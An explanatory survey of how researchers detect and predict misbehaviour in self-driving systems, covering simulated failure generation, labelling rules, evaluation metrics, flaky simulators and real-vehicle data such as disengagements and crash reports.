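# Detecting misbehaviour in self-driving systems with simulation and real-vehicle data

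## What driving misbehaviour is and what a detector does

A self-driving system is software that drives a car using readings from its sensors. It misbehaves when it drives badly, for example by drifting out of its lane, hitting another vehicle or breaking a traffic rule. A misbehaviour detector is a separate program that runs beside the driving system and raises an alarm when the car is misbehaving or is about to, so that a human driver or a backup system can step in. Crashes on real roads are rare and dangerous, so researchers develop most detectors in simulators. It is harder to tell how well those detectors would work in a real car.

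### From sensors to steering

Engineers build driving systems in two main ways. One is a chain of modules, which *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes in open-source systems such as Baidu Apollo and Autoware. A localization module locates the car by combining data from satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar (a laser scanner). Perception detects and tracks surrounding road users, and prediction estimates where they will go next. Planning then computes a path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

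The other way is end-to-end driving, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form to PilotNet, a network that learned from human driving to turn camera images into steering. The same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on the route, so later networks also took a navigation command as input. Many current networks output a planned path instead of a steering angle and keep maps and detected objects as internal steps. "End-to-end" now mostly means that engineers train all the parts together for the final driving task.

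The driving system's design affects what information a detector can use. In a chain of modules, the detector can read the messages passed between them. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, adds that engineers can trace a failure to its source more easily in such a chain than in a single network.

### When driving counts as misbehaviour

Misbehaviour is driving that breaks a requirement on the whole vehicle. The definition goes back to *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019), which defines a deep neural network (DNN) as misbehaving when, because of its outputs, "the overall system that contains the DNN does not respect its requirements". The requirements may concern comfort as well as safety, so jerky steering could count. Stocco and Calzana's experiments counted only collisions and leaving the road. Cheng and colleagues count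 only collisions, and Kuhn counts disengagements on test drives, so two detectors that "predict failures" may be predicting different events.

Failure is hard to define by steering angle because a bend in the road has no single correct angle. Stocco and Calzana imagine a car coming to a 90-degree bend. The network may choose some steering angle at 60 mph and half that angle at 30 mph, and either can be acceptable. Even with a human driver's angle for comparison, nobody can say in advance how many degrees of difference make an error, but an observer can establish whether a series of steering commands ended with the car off the road.

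Driving is also a feedback loop, because each steering command changes what the camera films next. To measure the effect of this feedback, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested each of three public steering networks offline and online on 90 simulated scenarios. In the offline test, the network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its steering angles differed from reference angles by less than 2.5° on average. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two limits correspond because a car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time, and over that distance a course 2.5° off takes the car about a metre to the side.

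The three networks passed offline but failed online in 40, 57 and 53 of the 90 scenarios, respectively. In one such run the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because the small errors added up. The opposite result, a large average error with acceptable driving, occurred in only two of the 270 comparisons, both on roads too short for the drift to grow.

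Those networks date from 2016 and only steered, but the problem is not limited to them. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, had already found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. For recent planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the distance between planned and recorded paths does not reliably track driving quality in a simulator. In its own comparison of eight planners, however, an offline score combining other measures had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving quality. The part of that score for progress along the route reached 0.83, and the part for avoiding collisions only 0.45. Eight planners is a small sample, and some still changed places between the two rankings.

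### Unusual inputs, model errors and system-level failures

Papers on detectors use "failure" for at least three things: an input unlike the training data, a wrong output from one component, and misbehaviour of the whole car. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Researchers call an unusual input *out-of-distribution*. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier on a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original photographs, 80.4% when their brightness was doubled, and 37.9% when it was quadrupled. A detector that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. It would also accept the roughly 6% of original photographs that the classifier got wrong, since nothing about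 those images is unusual. There is also no obvious brightness at which an image becomes unusual. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a detector by the model errors it catches.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) keep both checks and add a third, which tests whether the system is operating in the conditions, such as weather or location, that engineers designed it for. Their test case is an aircraft's runway detector, but the idea of a fixed operating domain comes from cars.

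A model error may have no effect on the driving. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, describe a simulated scene in which a prediction module wrongly predicts that a row of parked cars will turn, but the car still drives as it should. In another scene, the module predicts that a stopped truck will pull away, and the car changes lane and collides. Even the same wrong prediction can be dangerous or harmless, depending on what the other vehicle does. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a neighbouring car that the module predicts will stay in its lane. The mistake is dangerous if that car turns into the self-driving car's lane, but harmless if it turns the other way.

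Nakamura and colleagues separate the costly errors from the harmless ones with a quantity called regret. After the drive, they take what the other road users actually did, find the action that would have earned the planner the highest reward, and subtract the reward of the action the car took:

regret = max over actions *a* of R(*a*, what others did) − R(action taken, what others did)

Regret calculated from raw rewards does not compare well between scenes. The truck collision had a regret of 11.4, slightly lower than the 11.7 for an aggressive swerve at an intersection. Replacing each reward with the probability of that action among the alternatives made the collision score clearly worse, at 0.56 against 0.34 for the swerve. The calculation needs hindsight, so it suits labelling recorded drives better than raising live alarms.

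The steering run with errors below 1° is an example of the remaining case, a system-level failure without any model error large enough to flag. The example is slightly imperfect because the networks had trained on real footage, and the simulated images differed somewhat from it. But small errors can add up even when the images resemble the training data.

For a car, system-level failures ultimately matter most. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue for this reason that roboticists should judge unusual inputs by their effect on the whole robot's decisions. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, instead tests detectors on frames where the driving system's map or planned path has a large error. A planned path can differ greatly from the recorded one and still be safe, so success on this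 test is evidence about model errors and only indirectly about crashes.

### From score to alarm

A detector repeats the same steps many times a minute, whatever kind of misbehaviour it flags. It takes in data such as camera images, the car's speed and steering, its planned path or messages between modules. It uses this data to compute a score that should rise with danger, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The alarm can prompt a human to take over or start an automatic manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

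Cheng and colleagues' detector takes the last ten frames of signals from perception, prediction, planning and control, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. One pass takes about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. SelfOracle, Stocco and Calzana's detector, averages its recent scores and compares the average with a threshold, so one odd frame does not set off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms.

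Some detectors recognise trouble that has already begun. Farid and colleagues built one that compares the danger the car is in now, measured for example by its closeness to other vehicles, with the range of danger that earlier predictions implied. It raises an alarm when the current danger falls at the worst end of that range, which means the prediction has already gone wrong in a way that matters. By then, the car may not have time to react. Kuhn cites research in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain control of a car that had been driving itself, and argues for predicting failures in advance.

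Prediction changes what counts as a correct alarm. Cheng and colleagues label a frame unsafe if a collision follows within *H* seconds:

unsafe at time *t* if 0 < (time of collision − *t*) ≤ *H*, with *H* = 3

They took the three seconds from research on systems that tighten seat belts before a crash, and they warn that this may not be enough time to prevent one. Lead time is the time between the first correct alarm and the misbehaviour. SelfOracle's lead time reached 6 seconds in simulation, and Kuhn predicted disengagements up to 7 seconds ahead. A warning of that length could be enough for automatic braking, but it might well be too short for a driver who had stopped paying attention.

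### The networks inside a detector

Most learned detectors contain one or both of two kinds of neural network. An autoencoder learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. Its first half, the encoder, squeezes an image into a short list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. Because the list is much shorter than the image, the network cannot simply pass every pixel through, and has to pick up the regularities of the images it trains on. An autoencoder that has trained only on sunny roads tends to make a poor copy of a road in heavy rain. The reconstruction error measures how poor. Stocco and Calzana compute it as the average squared difference between the pixels of an image *x* and its copy *x′*:

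d(*x*, *x′*) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (*x* − *x′*)²

W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel and channel. One common variant, the variational autoencoder, learns a probability distribution over the short lists.

A recurrent network processes a sequence by carrying an internal state from one frame to the next, so its output depends on earlier frames as well as the current one. The usual type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new frame to add. This is useful in driving because a single image may look harmless even when the last two seconds show the car drifting towards the kerb.

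Training can be supervised or unsupervised. In supervised training, developers give the network labelled examples, here "safe" and "unsafe", and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels. Cheng and colleagues trained their detector this way, which requires examples of failure. For highway driving, one of their two settings, they had 107 simulated scenarios, of which 33 ended in a collision, and only 3.1% of the frames were unsafe. Unsupervised training uses no failure labels. The autoencoders in SelfOracle were trained on normal driving alone, on the reasoning that nobody can list unexpected conditions beforehand. Such a detector measures how unfamiliar its input is, so it has the weakness shown by the brightened photographs.

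The same type of network can be trained with or without labels. Kuhn trained an LSTM with labels to recognise driving that ends in a disengagement, while Stocco and Calzana trained one without labels to predict the next camera image and used its error as the score.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its alarms with what happened. They may count single frames, windows (short runs of consecutive frames) or whole trips. The table shows one result from Stocco and Calzana, who ran SelfOracle with a variational autoencoder. The drives were by DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network, in simulated darkness, rain, fog and snow. Each window lasts about three seconds.

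| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Window before a misbehaviour | 149 | 47 |
| Safe window | 304 | 1,970 |

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of windows before a misbehaviour that the detector flags, here 149 of 196, or 76%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe windows that it flags, here 304 of 2,274, or 13%. The same detector flagged only about 4% of safe windows in the weather the autoencoder had trained on, so a false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing the driving conditions.

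*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 149 of 453, or 33%. The detector flagged only 13% of the safe windows, but there were so many more safe windows than dangerous ones that two alarms in three were false. Precision therefore depends on the base rate, the share of windows that come before a failure, which is about 8% in the table. If the base rate were 1%, with the same recall and false positive rate, about one alarm in eighteen would be correct. Some papers also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.46 here.

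All these figures are for one threshold. To compare detectors across thresholds, researchers vary the threshold over its whole range and plot the results. The curve of recall against false positive rate is the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous window scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Perfect scores also give an AUPRC of 1, but random scores give roughly the base rate. The detector in the table reached an AUROC of 0.90 and an AUPRC of 0.35.

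When failures are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and a low AUPRC. In Cheng and colleagues' highway test, 2.7% of the frames were unsafe, and their detector scored an AUROC of 0.87 and an AUPRC of 0.21. That AUPRC is far better than the 0.03 or so expected by chance. Still, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of about 5%, the detector caught 47% of the unsafe frames, and four in five of the frames it flagged were safe.

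## Producing and labelling failures in simulation

To measure recall or precision, researchers need recordings in which the car fails, but public driving data sets contained almost none. Stocco and Calzana looked at the road images that Udacity, an online course provider, had released for training steering networks, in which no car crashes or leaves the road. Recordings of crashes would also have been of limited use, because another driving system would have steered differently and soon filmed different images. Stocco and Calzana therefore let their driving systems crash in Udacity's simulator, which runs on the Unity video game engine.

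Developers train driving systems to drive well in the simulator, so researchers have to induce failures deliberately. They can worsen the weather, damage the driving model or search for dangerous traffic situations. The choice of method matters for detectors because each produces failures with different causes and warning signs.

### Bad weather and darkness

Stocco and Calzana trained three public steering networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, on 124,638 images recorded while people drove in simulated sunshine. Each network could then drive several laps of the three tracks without failing. Next, they used scripts to change the conditions while the networks drove. One script moved the sun and moon through a full day and night every 60 seconds. Others surrounded the car with particles of rain, snow or fog and varied their number over the same 60-second cycle. Rain, for example, ranged from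 100 to 10,000 particles a second. Because the cycle was so short, the car met the same stretch of track in both mild and severe conditions.

Three networks each drove three tracks in eight conditions: sunshine, the day and night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day and night cycle combined with each of those three kinds of weather. This made 72 runs of two laps each. The version of the paper published at ICSE 2020, a software engineering conference, reports 778,592 images and 765 collisions or road departures in total. About 122,000 of the images come from the sunny runs.

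The game engine recorded the failures automatically. It tracked a simplified shape of the car's body and ran a short piece of code whenever that shape touched something. Contact with anything other than the road counted as a crash or a road departure. After a failure, the simulator moved the car to the start of the next section of track and the run continued.

The same networks had driven safely in sunshine, so the weather probably caused most of these failures. Nearly every failure comes with an unfamiliar image, so the data set favours detectors of unfamiliar images. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) added a milder test, which kept the sky bright and ran DAVE-2 through rain, fog and snow at ten intensities each.

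Tests in bad weather miss failures caused by unfamiliar objects and situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) studies these failures with 100 pairs of short routes built in CARLA, an open-source simulator with city traffic. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven recent driving models, the change lowered the success rate by 22.8% on average, relative to the unaltered routes. When large obstacles blocked the whole road, a model called TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. Another test placed a wall across the road, in most versions printed with a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest models scored close to 100 on the matching routes without the wall and zero with it.

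### Damaged driving models

In mutation testing, engineers put deliberate faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them. With a neural network, they can put the faults into its training. Stocco and colleagues used faulty versions of DAVE-2 produced by a tool called DeepCrime, for example by mislabelling training images or setting a poor learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the weights). They let these "mutants" drive in sunshine, discarded those that failed consistently, and kept 20 one-lap runs.

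The experiments produced 349 failures. About two thirds came from the 20 mutant laps, or roughly eleven per lap, and the rest came from 51 laps in bad weather, or roughly two per lap.

Mutants fail on images that look normal, so they can test a detector in a way that bad weather cannot. In one run, a mutant missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on, and SelfOracle's reconstruction error passed the alarm threshold only after the car had left the track. But a network that fails eleven times in a sunny lap would probably not pass a developer's first tests. Mutants are therefore a fair model of a driving system still in development, as Stocco and colleagues intended, but a less convincing model of a finished system's rare mistakes.

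### Searching for dangerous traffic

In the experiments with weather and mutants, the car only had to follow a track. To produce collisions with other road users, researchers describe a traffic situation with a list of adjustable numbers, such as the speeds of the other cars and the moment one of them cuts in. Cheng and colleagues used 20 such numbers for a highway and 10 for an intersection, and drew their values at random. In the runs they collected for training, the collision rate was 62% at the intersection, twice the rate on the highway. Those rates depend on how dangerous the researchers made the scenarios, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same driving system would crash on a real road.

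When collisions are rare, random sampling wastes simulation time. Search methods score each run by how close it came to a failure, for example by the smallest distance to another vehicle. They keep the most dangerous scenarios, change them slightly and run them again. Cheng and colleagues use a similar search to find scenarios that their detector misclassifies. Guided search is still slow. Of two established tools, DriveFuzz needed about 19 minutes per failure and AV-Fuzzer needed about 20 simulations.

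Searching over a simulator's parameters produces failures caused by interactions between several vehicles. It cannot produce situations that those parameters don't describe, so a search over speeds and starting positions will never place hay bales across the road. If the other cars can move without restriction, the search can also produce collisions that no driver could have avoided.

### Using near misses to guide the search

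*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi et al., 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that searches runs that ended safely for moments when the car nearly failed. Foresee first uses the recorded movements to pick out vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians that came within 50 metres. It ranks those that crossed the car's path closely highest, with pedestrians ahead of vehicles. For vehicles that did not cross the car's path, it slightly varies the car's speed and rate of turning and checks whether any of the resulting paths would have passed within 2 metres of them.

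Foresee then cuts a 6- or 10-second clip around each of the riskiest moments. It restarts the simulation at the beginning of the clip and runs four altered versions, in which a nearby vehicle becomes a different model or receives a random steering command.

Naziri and colleagues tested Foresee in CARLA on two neural driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser. For comparison, they also selected the moments to alter either randomly or by the score of SelfOracle, the earlier failure predictor. The table shows how many collisions each method found, averaged over three repetitions, with 10-second clips and up to four risky moments per run.

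| Driving system | Random choice | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| TransFuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Naziri and colleagues also rate it as 2.49 times as fast as random choice and 1.42 times as fast as SelfOracle, based on the area under the curve of collisions found over time. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. On TransFuser, the advantage over random choice was very small compared with the variation between results.

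The comparison with SelfOracle is also somewhat unfair. SelfOracle detects unfamiliar images, and these runs took place in ordinary sunny weather, where the images may look normal even when the car is on a collision course. An exhaustive search, which altered a clip around every second of every InterFuser run, is a stricter comparison. It found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours, about a tenth of the time.

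The search method also affects which failures end up in the data. About three quarters of Foresee's collisions were with the side of another vehicle. The same procedure guided by SelfOracle's score found almost as many rear collisions as side collisions. A detector trained on Foresee's output would therefore learn mainly about side impacts. Some of these collisions may also be unrealistic, because the random steering command can take any value that the simulator accepts, although Naziri and colleagues describe their changes as small.

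### Two ways to label a recording

After recording a crash, researchers still have to decide which earlier frames a detector should flag. Stocco and Calzana label whole windows and leave a gap before the crash, while Cheng and colleagues label every frame within a fixed time of the crash.

The window rule works backwards and forwards from each failure:

1. Mark the frame in which the car crashes or leaves the road.
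2. Ignore the next 60 frames. This is the recovery period (Stocco and Calzana say "healing period"), in which the car gets back to normal driving.
3. Ignore the 50 frames before the failure. This is the reaction period, the time that a driver or backup system would need to respond to an alarm.
4. Label the 30 frames before the reaction period as an anomalous window, in which the detector should raise an alarm.
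5. Divide the remaining frames into normal windows of 30 frames, in which any alarm is false.

The simpler horizon rule labels frames in the last *H* = 3 seconds before a collision as unsafe and all others as safe. The run ends at the first collision.

The table shows both rules on one timeline, with the crash at time zero. It is based on an assumed rate of 10 frames per second, the lower end of the range for Stocco and Calzana's simulator.

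| Seconds from the crash | Window rule | Horizon rule |
|---|---|---|
| before −8 | normal: an alarm is false | safe: an alarm is false |
| −8 to −5 | anomalous: an alarm is correct | safe: an alarm is false |
| −5 to −3 | reaction period: ignored | safe: an alarm is false |
| −3 to 0 | reaction period: ignored | unsafe: an alarm is correct |
| 0 to 6 | recovery period: ignored | the run has ended |
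| after 6 | normal, or leading up to another crash | the run has ended |

No frame counts as dangerous under both rules. An alarm six seconds before the crash is a success under the window rule but a false alarm under the horizon rule. Even at 13 frames a second, the top of the simulator's range, the anomalous window would end almost four seconds before the crash.

The labelling rule affects what a detector learns if it trains on labels, as Cheng and colleagues' does. Suppose that, four seconds before a collision, another car starts to cut in. The horizon rule labels the first second of that manoeuvre safe, so training pushes the detector to give it a low score. The detector becomes good at recognising imminent collisions. Under the window rule, the same network would get no examples from the last five seconds before a failure. It would have to rely on earlier signs, such as thickening fog,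 and might give no warning as the car drifted off the road. SelfOracle trains without failure labels, so the rule changes only its measured performance.

Neither rule has a category for near misses. If the other car cuts in and misses by half a metre, every frame is labelled safe, even if the scene looks almost the same as one that ended in a crash. Foresee's results suggest that such scenes are common in runs without failures, and a detector that flags them will have a higher false positive rate.

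The rules also produce different numbers of examples. In Cheng and colleagues' training data, each collision yields about 59 unsafe frames. Doubling the horizon *H* to six seconds would raise the share of unsafe highway frames from 3% to about 6%, and with it the precision a detector could reach by chance. Under the window rule, a failure yields at most one anomalous window, and none if it follows another failure too closely. This probably explains why Stocco and Calzana's 765 failures produced only 526 anomalous windows, since a car that restarts in heavy rain may well crash again within seconds.

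The number of normal windows varies with the alarm threshold. Stocco and Calzana assume that a backup system takes over after an alarm, so they leave out any further false alarms that directly follow it. For DAVE-2 with a variational autoencoder, they counted 2,274 normal windows at one threshold and 3,142 at a stricter one. The false positive rates at the two thresholds therefore have different denominators.

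### Weather that gives the failure away

SelfOracle's performance hardly dropped when Stocco and Calzana lengthened the reaction period to about six seconds. They were surprised, and warned that their experimental design might partly explain the result because the weather worsened smoothly. On a 60-second cycle, rain or fog passes through at most a fifth of its range in six seconds, so fog thick enough to cause a crash was already thick six seconds earlier. An alarm at that point shows that the detector detected dangerous weather, but not that it could predict when or where the car would fail.

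In a rough check using Stocco and colleagues' later experiments, SelfOracle's long lead time did not carry over to failures without bad weather. The experiments tested SelfOracle on one-second windows that ended at different times before the failure. On the original weather runs, its recall was 79% one second ahead and 68% three seconds ahead. On the mutants in sunshine, recall fell from 59% to 3% over the same interval. Smoothly changing weather explains only part of this difference, because a camera image does not directly show that a network is damaged.

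The source of the safe examples also affects how hard the test is. Stocco and colleagues describe counting false alarms on separate sunny laps, so a detector that only distinguished rain from sunshine could achieve high recall with few false alarms. A harder test uses safe and unsafe driving in the same conditions, as Stocco and Calzana do by taking normal windows from the weather runs.

### The same test with different outcomes

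Labelling also relies on the assumption that the test scenario caused the recorded crash. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving system, checking requirements such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other vehicles. For the requirement with the most flaky tests in each combination, the share of flaky tests was 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74%. The 1% figure came from a simple lane-keeping test on an empty road.

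Few of these differences were obvious simulator errors. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared. In 11 others, a vehicle behaved erratically, for example by suddenly spinning around. The remaining 28 showed ordinary variations, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Repeating tests also found more failures. With Pylot, a modular driving system, single runs revealed 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle. Running each test ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 66.

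In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin looked for the source of the variation by fixing the weights and random settings of TransFuser++ and running it ten times through each of 128 CARLA scenarios. The number of recorded violations still differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31%). At one junction, the car passed safely in one run, got stuck in another and hit a car in a third. They suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew until the cars behaved differently. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave identical results in all 200 of its scenarios, but with a different driving system.

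In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in every run because of a software bug, but CARLA's collision sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. A data set that relied on this sensor would label the same driving as safe in one run and as a failure in another.

Possible causes of variation between runs include rounding errors in the physics calculations and changes in the order in which parallel tasks finish. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists delays in the driving software's own computations and messages as a possible cause. A real car has such delays too, so some of the variation may be realistic.

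Osikowicz and colleagues used an older version of CARLA, 0.9.10.1, and noted that newer releases were supposed to be more repeatable. Naziri and colleagues used the same version for Foresee's experiments, so they repeated them three times. Repeatability was still a problem in late 2026. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five runs of one CARLA test with identical settings produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, then diverged. In a case like this, the horizon rule gives the same labels every time because it uses nothing after the first collision, whereas the window rule could give different labels for the rest of the run.

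Researchers have dealt with flaky tests in several ways. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and excludes them from its data set. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in two simulators and prioritising those with the same outcome in both. Both approaches make the labels more reliable, but they tend to remove borderline situations, where a detector's output matters most. Amini and colleagues argue for discarding only the flaky tests that break the laws of physics, because the others may reveal real faults.

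Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment to find out how flaky the simulator is. Repeated runs could also improve the labels. If a car crashes in three runs out of ten from the same starting point, a risk of 0.3 is a better label for that starting point than "safe" or "unsafe". Both labelling rules instead treat the outcome of a single run as certain.

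## Collecting failures from real vehicles

Simulated failures are easy to produce and time, but they only show how a simulated car fails. For real failures, researchers depend on events that someone recorded for another purpose. These records include logs of safety drivers taking over, company crash reports, and school bus camera footage of robotaxis driving past. Each kind of record misses some failures, and outsiders can rarely obtain the sensor data that a detector needs.

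### Who holds the records

On a test drive, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the car seems about to do something dangerous. The car logs the exact time of this disengagement and a full recording of its sensor readings for the developer. Outsiders get much less data. For years, California required companies testing there to report their disengagements, but the public reports contained mileages, counts and short descriptions, without sensor data. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, which made their figures hard to compare.

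In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its Standing General Order (SGO). Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the details of one such crash, in which a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, collided with a passenger car. The robotaxi was driving straight ahead on a freeway in clear weather, with nobody at the wheel. The report also covers injuries, airbags, towing and the version of the driving system. It includes a note that involvement in a crash does not establish fault. The same data can include a robotaxi that runs a red light and one that another driver hits from behind at the light, so researchers still have to work out which crashes involved misbehaviour.

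Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA when they find a safety defect. Their recall filings describe the defect and how the company dealt with it, and can cover misbehaviour that never led to a crash. But a filing describes a pattern, and may sum up several incidents in one sentence.

Passengers, police, journalists and school districts record failures. Some of their reports appear in public collections such as the AI Incident Database (2026). That database has a single entry for 13 Waymo incidents in freeway construction zones, so counting entries would undercount failures. The entry relies on Waymo's own recall filing, so it is not independent evidence.

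| Source | Who holds it | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | The developer | Sensor data before each takeover | Failures that the driver did not notice |
| Crash reports | The regulator | Time, road, weather, damage and injuries | Misbehaviour without a crash |
| Recall filings | The regulator | The defect and a chronology | Single errors without a known pattern |
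| Outside recordings | School districts, police, passengers, news outlets | The car's behaviour as seen from outside | The car's sensor data and planned path |

### The BMW data set

Kuhn's thesis came partly out of a job in BMW's automated-driving division, so Kuhn could use the company's own recordings. In six months of test drives near Munich, BMW's cars recorded 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn kept the ten seconds before each one and added an equal number of ten-second sequences in which automated driving continued undisturbed. Together, the 5,098 sequences last just over 14 hours.

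Kuhn worked with three kinds of data from such sequences. The first is the state of the car, described by five numbers: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and rate of turning. The second is camera images, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. The third is the paths that the driving system planned. Each path consists of 30 points, and a ten-second sequence contains 100 paths. All of this data is available without looking inside the driving system, so the detectors that Kuhn trained on it could in principle work with other cars.

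Kuhn cut shorter samples from each sequence and labelled every sample from the ten seconds before a disengagement as a failure. This resembles the horizon rule for simulated crashes, which uses three seconds. If another car pulled in front two seconds before the disengagement, the first eight seconds show ordinary driving but are still labelled as failure. A detector can learn something useful from those eight seconds only if they contain some sign of danger, such as a busy junction ahead.

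The equal split between failures and undisturbed driving helps with training, since a network that always predicted "safe" would be wrong half the time. But it also gives the data set a failure base rate of 50%, far above that of any roadworthy car. The choice of undisturbed sequences also affects how hard the task is. If most takeovers happened in town and most of the undisturbed driving was on motorways, a detector could do well by telling the two kinds of road apart, just as a detector in a simulator can do well by recognising rain.

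### The disengagement as a label

Disengagements provide labels without extra work, because the safety driver has to be in the car anyway and each takeover marks the moment to label. The labels also reflect a trained person's judgement of the whole scene, so they can cover dangers that nobody has written a rule for.

However, a takeover prevents researchers from seeing what would have happened without it. If the driver brakes because a lorry is drifting closer, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked half a second later. Takeovers also depend on how cautious the driver is, and a company may tell its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. A detector trained on takeovers therefore learns to predict when test drivers lose confidence in the car, which often but not always coincides with dangerous driving. Developers can replay the scene in a simulator without the takeover to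 estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated road users react.

The car can also end automated driving by itself, for example when a sensor fails. Checks built into the driving system trigger these disengagements. A detector trained on many such disengagements may partly relearn the checks, which is useful only if it warns earlier than they do.

Takeovers also make lead time hard to interpret. An alarm seven seconds before a disengagement would come more than seven seconds before the crash, if there was going to be one. The recording may also contain signs that the driver is preparing to take over. For example, a hand tightening on the wheel could slightly shift the steering angle before the car registers the takeover. A detector that relied on signs of these preparations would do well on the recorded data but be useless with an inattentive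 driver, who makes none. Researchers could guard against this by ignoring the last second or two before each takeover, much as Stocco and Calzana ignore a reaction period before each simulated crash.

Unnoticed failures cause the opposite error. If the car follows a cyclist too closely and the safety driver does not react, the sequence counts as undisturbed and may end up among the safe examples. A justified alarm would then count as a false alarm, as with near misses in a simulator.

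Reviewers could correct some of these labels by watching the recordings. Several people could watch all fourteen hours of video and compare their judgements, but checking the months of driving that the undisturbed sequences came from would take far longer.

### Why better driving makes labels scarcer

Suppose that a driving system disengages once every 10,000 miles. Collecting as many examples as BMW did would then take

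2,549 × 10,000 miles = 25.49 million miles

BMW collected its data set in six months, during which its cars disengaged about 14 times a day. At one disengagement per 10,000 miles, they would have had to drive about 140,000 miles a day around Munich. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day at an average of 30 mph would cover only 24,000 miles a day, and at that rate would need almost three years to record as many disengagements. BMW's cars therefore almost certainly disengaged far more often than once per 10,000 miles, which means the data set shows the failures of a driving system still in development.

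The table gives the same calculation for other rates. The last column again assumes 30 mph, at which a car covers a twelfth of a mile in ten seconds.

| Miles per disengagement | Miles needed for 2,549 examples | Share of ten-second sequences that precede a disengagement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 255,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 25 million | 1 in 120,000 |
| 100,000 | 255 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

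If a driving system fails one-tenth as often, collecting the same number of labelled failures takes ten times as much driving. Older examples also become less useful, because a software update can remove one kind of failure and introduce another. After three years of collecting, many of the recorded failures would come from software versions no longer in use.

Robotaxi fleets cover such distances quickly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the fleet covers 25 million miles in about three months. But these cars carry no safety driver, so this mileage lacks the label that is easiest to collect, a safety driver taking over. The company can still log crashes and requests for remote help. For other misbehaviour, it depends on its own monitoring and on complaints from outside.

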